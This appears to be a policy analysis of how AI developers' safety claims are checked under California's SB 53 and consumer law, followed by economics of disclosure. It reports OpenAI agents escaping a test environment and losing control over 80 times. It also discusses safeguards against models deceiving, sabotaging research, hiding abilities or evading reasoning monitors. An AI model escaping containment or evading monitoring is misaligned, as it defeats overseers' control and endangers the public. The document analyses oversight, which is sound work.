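Developers write their own release reports and earn money from the releases those reports justify. Few probably lie outright, but a company that wants to release a model can settle many small questions in its own favour without noticing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

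Suppose again that a model scores 55 per cent on a biological weapons test with a threshold of 60. The developer might omit a second test on which the model did better. It might claim that testers made 300 attempts when they made 30. It might report everything accurately but have tested the model with a poorly written prompt. Or it might release the model without a filter that its safety framework requires. These failures leave different evidence, so no single kind of checker is likely to find them all.

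### Outside evaluators

Third-party evaluators are most useful for catching poor tests, because they can run better ones. They can also find faults in the model, as SecureBio did when an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra failed its test about DNA orders. But an evaluator that sees only the model cannot tell whether the company left a second test out of its report. It can check a published score only if it has the same tasks and model version. It would also need access to the company's systems and records to find out whether a promised safeguard was running inside the company.

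An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient if it wants another contract. It can avoid this incentive by relying on donations or, like the UK AI Security Institute, on public money. But it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can decline to invite a harsh evaluator back.

Control over publication may matter more than payment. Suppose a model has a flaw that a competent evaluator finds 70 per cent of the time. A company that hires three independent evaluators has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one report that misses the flaw (1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 0.66). If the company can choose which findings to publish, readers may see an honest report from a competent evaluator and still draw the wrong conclusion. The company can prevent this by agreeing with each evaluator, before testing starts, that the evaluator will publish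 whatever it finds except dangerous details.

Developers have not generally committed to outside review. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. California requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to involve any.

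Evaluators who work with several companies can also describe common practices that no single report would reveal. METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on prompts to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

### Auditors

An auditor starts with the company's records instead of the model. With full access to them, the auditor could find the second test, count the attempts and see whether anyone switched on the filter. The auditor is less likely to catch the clumsy prompt, because a framework that requires only "appropriate" testing provides no standard for faulting the prompt.

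Financial auditors have firmer rules to apply. Gallagher points out that American companies do not write their own accounting standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit overseen by a federal regulator, writes them. By contrast, Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework it wrote for Californian law, because Anthropic designed that framework to be easy to pass. Nobody has carried out such an audit, so this is a critic's guess, but any company that sets its own standard can make it easy to pass.

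Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed an arrangement closer to the financial one. The government would choose the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. The verification organisations in the federal FRONTIER Act resemble these bodies more than Illinois's compliance auditors do.

### Employees

The people who ran the tests may be the only ones who know about the second test and the clumsy prompt, so an employee can reveal an omission that no outsider had reason to suspect. But she may have seen only part of the evidence, and speaking up can end her career.

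SB 53 protects some of these people. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Leaks to a newspaper do not get the same protection, and an engineer in another department would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. When the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, the attorney general's office encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*.

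### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

Watchdog groups work mostly from published documents, comparing what a company promised with what its system card describes. This lets them spot broken commitments and visible gaps, but they cannot judge a test whose details the company kept private, and they can catch a false statement only if other public evidence contradicts it.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, made an early attempt to use SB 53 this way. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds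 on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at this level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a release would have broken the law.

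Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

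Several critics rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's reading may be sensible as policy, because a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is less able to cause serious damage by itself. Its defence is weaker on the evidence. OpenAI assumed the model was dangerous at hacking because it could not rule that out, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked dangerous autonomy, even though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing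 tasks autonomously.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called OpenAI's potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework if it publishes and justifies the change, so OpenAI could have changed its rule openly if it thought the rule was too strict.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for large-scale internal use.

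In another February case, the Midas Project had to infer which model Google was running. Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, because Deep Think ran on that model, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google published a card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The group inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible, but an outsider could not check it.

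### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it the framework that SB 53 requires. The document describes "risk tiers" from one to three and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the three major releases that followed: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The group counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It said it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document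 explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements.

The text partly supports each side. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It set out no tiers for harmful manipulation and described its approach there as exploratory. But it also wrote, without that qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

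The missing label matters little for biology, because the second and third tiers closely match the "High" and "Critical" levels of the Preparedness Framework and readers can translate between them. They cannot do this for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. If OpenAI assessed that risk under its legal framework, SB 53 required it to summarize the assessment in the release report. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have departed from its legal framework.

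OpenAI's best reply is probably that it published the substance without the label. The second tier for loss of control depends partly on whether a model can evade monitoring of its reasoning, and the GPT-6 Astra card covers monitorability at length. The tiers also depend partly on AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework covers. A court might accept this as a summary, but readers would still have to guess which tier OpenAI thought the model had reached, and therefore which safeguards it owed them.

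### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorneys general can demand documents, which can reveal omissions and false statements that a watchdog could only suspect, and they can ask a court to impose penalties. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

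The power to demand documents does not guarantee good answers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's inquiry with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state says OpenAI did admit in the inquiry to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

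Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. It concerns the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The breach began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. The state makes two claims.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the breach, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

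The second claim is that OpenAI's development and testing amount to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI told the public, so the state could bring it against a developer that had published nothing.

The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties.

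OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Those statements are relevant to whether OpenAI needs a court order now, but they do not answer the claim that its earlier assurances were misleading. No court has ruled on either point.

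The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on nuisance. The state has not brought a separate claim under SB 53, California's statute for frontier developers. SB 53 could still matter, because a practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Neither of the Midas Project's allegations is central to the case.

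Differences between the two laws may explain this choice. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach, and it excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended.

### Policing safety claims with consumer law

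To use consumer law against a release report, a prosecutor needs a specific statement, evidence of what was true at the time, and a reason to think the statement would mislead people. If a system card states that staff watch every dangerous test as it runs, but nobody is on duty at weekends, the staff rota would show that the statement was false. "We take monitoring seriously" would be much harder to challenge, because no fact clearly contradicts it.

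A literally true statement can also mislead. If a company ran five tests, published only the lowest score and described its model as "below the threshold", it might face a deception claim even though the score was real. Such a claim is harder to make over a poor test unless the company exaggerated how good the test was. OpenAI may argue that it described its safeguards accurately and that they then failed, which would be unfortunate but not deceptive. The state's evidence that OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble is therefore important.

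The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A defendant would owe $50,000 if the judge counted each of 20 misleading posts as a violation, or $2.5 billion if the judge instead counted each of a million people who read them. Neither extreme is likely, but the range makes it harder for a company to treat penalties under this law as a fixed business cost.

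States without a frontier AI law can also use consumer law. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive for deceptive practices, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the July breach, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to the company that it might have violated consumer protection and data-privacy statutes (City & State PA, 2026). By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harms from its chatbot.

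Private groups can try the same route, but they must also show that they lost money or property. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint opens by quoting the companies' warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs are entitled to use such statements, but company lawyers may conclude that candour about risk is dangerous too.

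### Why a company might write a vague framework

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking the framework it wrote, so the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose a framework contains ten precise promises, and the company has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each one at each release. With six releases a year, it would break three promises on average and have about a 95 per cent chance of breaking at least one. Replacing all ten with a sentence about "appropriate" measures would remove most of that risk without changing how anyone tests a model. Staff would still follow the precise rules if the company moved them to an internal manual, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

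xAI's experience shows how a precise promise can backfire. In August 2025 the company published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher reports xAI's explanation that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Anyone could see the conflict, because the promise contained a number. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a lawyer advising xAI today would have good reason to suggest taking the number out.

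*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, is the best evidence of how precise these documents were before SB 53 took effect. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

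The total score is only a rough measure of precision, since a company could also gain points by having a senior risk officer or internal audits, but some of the detailed findings address precision more directly. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. The researchers concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments.

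SB 53 cannot fully explain why these frameworks are vague, because companies wrote them before the law applied. Some companies may have expected the law, but they also had an honest reason to be vague, since they did not know what their next models could do. Scoring the same companies' 2026 frameworks would show whether legal liability had made them vaguer.

More suggestively, Anthropic and OpenAI have since each come to have one document for the law and another for their voluntary policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers situations where its practices go beyond legal requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its voluntary policy's core commitment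 to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, so the incentive to promise less does not come only from the law.

Having two documents probably leaves the more detailed promises outside SB 53's requirement that a developer follow its framework. There is an innocent reason for having both, because Californian and European law define risks differently from the companies' own policies, and a company may want to try a stricter policy without facing a penalty each time it changes its mind.

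A company still has some reasons to be precise. Customers and potential employees may prefer a developer that makes clear promises, and compliance with a precise rule is easier to prove. SB 53's penalties are also too small to deter the largest developers, which weakens their incentive to be vague as well as to comply. Three violations at the maximum penalty would cost $3 million, far less than delaying a major model by a month. A public finding that the company had broken a safety law would hurt it more than the fines.

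Consumer law can cover some promises that SB 53 does not, because it applies to misleading statements about voluntary policies as well as legally required ones. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies", whatever their status under SB 53. If the state wins on that point, companies will have more reason both to keep their voluntary promises and to make fewer of them.

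## Economic models and evidence from disclosure laws in other industries

If companies respond to a disclosure law by promising less, customers might be better than the law at getting information out of them. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, customers can get companies to disclose information by assuming the worst of any that stay silent. Few of those conditions hold for the risks of AI models. But compulsory disclosure also has problems, which other industries have experienced for decades.

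### Why silence can give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes may each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and can withhold it, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If a box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty. The seller therefore does best by labelling every box with the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them.

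Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which companies voluntarily disclose their quality, one group after another. Suppose that many companies sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If every company stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay $50. Companies above 50 can earn more by publishing their quality. Once they do, the silent companies range from 0 to 50 and buyers pay them only $25, so those above 25 publish too. The price buyers pay the remaining silent companies falls to $12.50, then $6.25, and so on, until only a company with a quality of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

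If publishing costs money, the process stops earlier. Suppose it costs $10 and that every company below some quality *t* stays silent. Buyers pay the silent companies their average quality, *t*/2. A company exactly at *t* earns the same either way:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

A fifth of the companies therefore stay silent. Forcing them to publish would cost $10 each and give buyers little information. In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) cite Jovanovic's proof that compulsory disclosure is wasteful when companies stay silent only because of the cost of disclosing.

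If AI developers were in this position, a developer that released a model without a report would lose business until it published one, and a legal duty to publish would add little.

### Why the argument is weaker for AI risk

In these economic models, the buyer is the person who suffers from a bad product, but many of the people an AI model endangers will never buy it. Suppose the quality in the example is safety, and buyers will pay only 10 cents a point for it because other people bear most of the harm. The safest company can then charge $10 for its safety if it publishes, which only covers the cost of publishing. It can charge $5 if every company stays silent, so no company publishes. At this publishing cost, disclosure stops once buyers will pay less than 20 cents a point. Some buyers may even prefer the more dangerous product, since a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful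 to a security firm.

Grossman also assumes that the seller knows the product's quality. A developer that has said nothing about biological weapons may have found something alarming or may never have tested for it, and outsiders often cannot tell which. If publishing is free but one company in ten has not tested its product, buyers have to allow for the chance that a silent company is one of these, whose average quality is 50. The calculation then gives a cut-off of 24, so almost a quarter of the companies that have tested can withhold their results without buyers being able to distinguish them from companies that have not tested. If half the companies have not tested, the cut-off rises to about 41.

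Buyers also need to be able to absorb what a company publishes. Milgrom considered a salesman who has many facts about his product and a buyer who can absorb only a few, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a company runs ten tests whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and publishes the best three, those three will average about 82, although all ten average 50. A buyer who knows that there were ten tests can allow for this, but readers of a system card usually don't know how many tests the company ran.

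Finally, the buyer must be able to check the claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A claim that a model could not help an expert design a new virus is closer to the doctor's. Sellers sometimes hire a certifier to solve this problem, but a certificate is only as reliable as the certifier's checks. In a study by Edelman that Dranove and Jin describe, websites with a seal from the certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one, apparently because TRUSTe did little to verify them.

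Grossman's solution for qualities that are hard to check is a warranty. If buyers can see when a product fails, the seller can promise to pay for failures, and buyers can infer that a seller who refuses has a poor product. This works for a car that breaks down, but it would not work for a model that helps to start a pandemic, because no developer could pay for the damage.

Unravelling is often incomplete even for simple products. Before American law required nutrition labels, many producers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle. According to Dranove and Jin, Mathios found that fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and that the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once labels became compulsory. Buyers had evidently not taken a missing label to mean that a dressing was among the fattiest.

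High-quality firms may also choose not to disclose. Since 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, have been able to choose whether to receive a hygiene grade that the county posts online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, reports that only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants that earned an A, the better ones were less likely to have it posted. The researchers think these restaurants were showing that they did not need a grade. A well-known AI developer might withhold its risk evaluations for the same reason, so customers could not safely treat its silence as evidence of bad results.

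### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A law that forces companies to publish what they know may lead them to find out less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study companies that do not know how much harm their products cause but can pay to find out. Buyers know how harm varies across products in general, but not whether a particular company has tested. A company that tests will publish a good result and hide a bad one if disclosure is voluntary, but must publish the result whether good or bad if disclosure is compulsory.

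Companies have more reason to test when disclosure is voluntary. They can hide a bad result, and a company that has not tested has nothing to publish, so buyers suspect it of hiding one. More companies therefore test, and some publish good results that buyers would not otherwise have seen. When disclosure is compulsory, fewer companies test, but buyers learn every result.

Polinsky and Shavell show with numerical examples that either rule can be better. In two of them, 90% of buyers value a product at 5 and the other 10% value it at 7, and its expected harm is either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half the companies and 1 for the other half. The two examples differ only in the probability that the expected harm is 4. They measure welfare as what buyers gain from the product, minus the harm and the cost of testing.

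| | 80% chance of the lower harm | 25% chance of the lower harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests if disclosure is compulsory | Companies with the cheap test | Nobody |
| Who tests if disclosure is voluntary | Companies with the cheap test | Companies with the cheap test |
| Welfare if disclosure is compulsory | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Welfare if disclosure is voluntary | 0.70 | 0.163 |

When the lower harm is likely, the same companies test under both rules, so compulsory disclosure is better because buyers also learn the bad results. When the lower harm is unlikely, a test is worth 0.175 to a company that must publish the result and about 0.218 to one that can hide a bad result. The cheap test costs more than the first amount but less than the second, so companies with the cheap test run it only if disclosure is voluntary. Voluntary disclosure is only slightly better in this case, and Polinsky and Shavell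 could not find a simple rule for predicting which system would do better.

The effect could be much stronger if a bad result costs a company more than a lower price. Suppose that a developer can test its model for $2 million. A good result would bring in $5 million of extra business, and a bad one, once public, would cost $20 million in delays, lost sales and lawsuits. The developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a bad result. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the market thinks no better or worse of a silent company under one rule than under the other. If the developer can hide a bad result, it expects to gain $1.5 million by testing:

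0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5

If it must publish whatever it finds, it expects to lose $4.5 million:

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 − 2 = −4.5

This example is harsher than Polinsky and Shavell's model. In their model, even a company that must disclose what it learns always gets some value from the information, before subtracting the cost of the test, because it can use the information to set a better price.

If the developer must publish its results, testing is worthwhile only when it thinks the chance of a bad result is below 12 per cent, compared with up to 60 per cent if it can hide a bad result. A duty to publish therefore stops developers from running the tests they have most reason to worry about, while they still run those they expect to pass.

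AI developers have other reasons to test their models. They need to know what a model can do to sell it, and a high score on a hacking test may attract customers as well as alarm the public. Developers are most likely to skip tests that can bring only bad news, such as a test of whether a model would help a beginner grow a dangerous virus.

### Requiring the test as well

The answer changes if the law also requires the test. The developer in the example can no longer avoid a bad result by skipping the test, so making it publish the result does not reduce testing. It might still cancel the release if it expected to earn less than $4.5 million from the model, but a leading model earns far more than that. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate their products, it should make them disclose what they find.

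No government can choose perfectly which tests to require, because it knows less than the companies about what to look for. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American manufacturers had to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Manufacturers also had to test whether a mattress resisted a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke was toxic.

A developer can exploit this kind of gap by choosing a weak test. Suppose that a careful test would reveal a danger 30 per cent of the time and a clumsy one only 6 per cent of the time, that both cost the same, and that readers cannot tell them apart. With the clumsy test, the developer expects to gain 0.94 × 5 − 0.06 × 20 − 2 = $1.5 million, the same as when it could hide bad results. A law that only stops the developer from hiding a danger would therefore give it a reason to avoid finding one. To prevent this,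 the law also has to cover how testers elicit the model's capabilities, or let somebody repeat the test.

California's SB 53 largely lets large developers choose, in their own frameworks, which tests to run, so a developer can reduce what it has to report by promising fewer tests. The European Union's AI Act is better designed on this point because it requires developers to run evaluations.

Polinsky and Shavell also assume the state can, at least sometimes, find out whether a company has information it should have disclosed. They note that the state can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. Without that power, or an employee willing to come forward, a company could keep testing and deny it.

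Liability could in principle serve some of the same purposes as compulsory disclosure. In their model, if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, buyers no longer need to know about the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. If a company pays only when it has been careless, careful companies pay nothing for the harm they cause, so buyers need to know about the risk and the disclosure rules matter again. The first result depends on victims receiving full compensation, which is impossible for people who die in an attack.

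In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the harm falls on buyers, and their fear of it gives companies a reason to look for evidence that their products are safe. When the harm falls mostly on strangers, companies gain less from testing, whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. The case for requiring tests is therefore stronger for AI than for the ordinary products that Polinsky and Shavell had in mind.

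### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. A month after the broadcast, its supervisors voted to make each restaurant display the grade from its latest inspection on a standard card in its window. The rule took effect in January 1998.

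Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspections, sales-tax records and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Their main sample had 13,544 restaurants. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants earned about 5 per cent more with an A than with a B. They also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent, using the rest of California and other digestive illnesses for comparison.

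Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until they did, restaurants could choose whether to display the cards inspectors gave them. Voluntary display had much the same effect on hygiene as compulsory display. Unravelling might explain this, since customers can easily infer a poor grade from an empty window when every restaurant has been graded. But Jin and Leslie caution that the restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

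Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates they identified about adopting similar grades elsewhere. They also concluded that the grades probably had not caused it. Using hospital records from 1983 to 2009 instead of the original five years, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

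Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply with the same title as the paper it answered. They found that hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because the grades had also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned whether one county's grades could have cut illness by a fifth across the whole region at once. The end of an outbreak does seem a more likely explanation.

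Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about scores and revenue. But scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors are more generous, and Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to tell these apart. Without those figures, it is less certain that the kitchens became cleaner. Developers' test results have the same problem, because a model's score can improve when the model becomes safer or when the test becomes easier. For a risk such as engineered pandemics, developers have no equivalent of the hospital figures to show which happened.

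Evidence from New York is more encouraging but less carefully controlled. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a study by Firestone and Hedberg that compared the years before and after the city introduced letter grades. Salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state. Other changes in the city during those years could account for some of the fall.

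### Water, pollution and people who cannot switch

Diners can avoid a restaurant that posts a C hygiene grade. The people at risk from an AI model are more like households with a single water supplier, because they cannot protect themselves by switching providers.

Disclosure may help customers even when they cannot switch suppliers. Dranove and Jin describe research by Bennear and Olmstead on a 1996 change to American law that made water suppliers disclose contaminant levels. In Massachusetts, larger suppliers had to mail the reports directly to their customers, few of whom could have switched to another supplier. These suppliers cut their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Their managers may have feared complaints, bad publicity or attention from regulators, or may simply have disliked telling thousands of people that their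 water was contaminated.

Pollution is a closer parallel, because the people it harms are often not customers. In India, the Green Rating Project published environmental ratings of the country's largest pulp and paper plants. Powers, Blackman and colleagues (also reviewed by Dranove and Jin) found that the dirty plants significantly reduced their pollution while the cleaner ones did not. Plants in wealthier communities responded more. Publication seems to have worked best where neighbours had the means to put pressure on the plants, which is less reassuring for people in poor countries who might be harmed by a model developed in California.

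A 1986 US law created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of industrial pollution. The inventory's effect is harder to isolate than that of the water reports, because companies estimate their own releases and no comparable figures exist from before the law.

These examples weaken the objection that disclosure is useless unless customers act on it. But an AI developer often chooses its own test and limit, whereas a water supplier measures known contaminants against a legal limit, and an outsider with a sample can repeat the measurement.

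### Improving the number instead of the product

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania introduced report cards on heart surgery, showing patient death rates for hospitals and surgeons. A surgeon can lower her patients' death rate by operating better or by refusing patients who are likely to die. Suppose she treats 100 ordinary patients, of whom 2 per cent die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 15 per cent die. She loses five patients out of 120, a death rate of 4.2 per cent. If she turns away the very ill patients, the rate falls to 2 per cent, although she is no better at surgery.

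Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of illness that the records leave out. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied national data on older patients at risk of heart surgery and, as Dranove and Jin report, found that the cards led hospitals and surgeons to select their patients. Ho and colleagues summarise the 2003 paper's conclusion as an overall loss to society. Publishing the information probably left some people who needed an operation worse off.

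An AI developer can leave out difficult tests to improve its published results, much as a hospital can turn away difficult patients. If a law required developers to publish the share of dangerous requests that their filters stopped, a company could improve its figure by testing with requests that are easier to recognise as dangerous. Specifying the requests in advance would help, though companies might then train their filters to recognise those requests.

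Companies can also neglect whatever they do not have to publish. The US government collects many measures of nursing home quality but publishes only some. According to Dranove and Jin, Lu found that after publication began, homes did not improve significantly on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Chen's results for the same programme are more favourable, with worse homes improving relative to better ones, especially where they faced more competition. In AI, the new state laws require developers to disclose much more about catastrophic risk than about everyday enforcement. A developer with a fixed number of safety staff might therefore move some of them from investigating fraud and threats to testing models for biological weapons risks. That might be the right choice, but the law would have pushed the company towards it without anyone deciding that it was.

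The people who check companies respond to incentives too. Garages that test car emissions can win business by passing cars that should fail, so many American motor vehicle departments send anonymous testers to catch them. A regulator could similarly test third-party evaluators by giving them a model with a planted flaw. Making evaluators declare who pays them is a weaker remedy. Dranove and Jin cite Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, who argue that people do not discount biased advice enough after such a declaration, and that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate.

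### Which conditions release reports meet

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called compulsory disclosure a "spectacular failure", as Ho and colleagues note. They argue that lawmakers keep requiring documents that most people do not read, would not understand and could not use, and that each new document competes with the others for attention.

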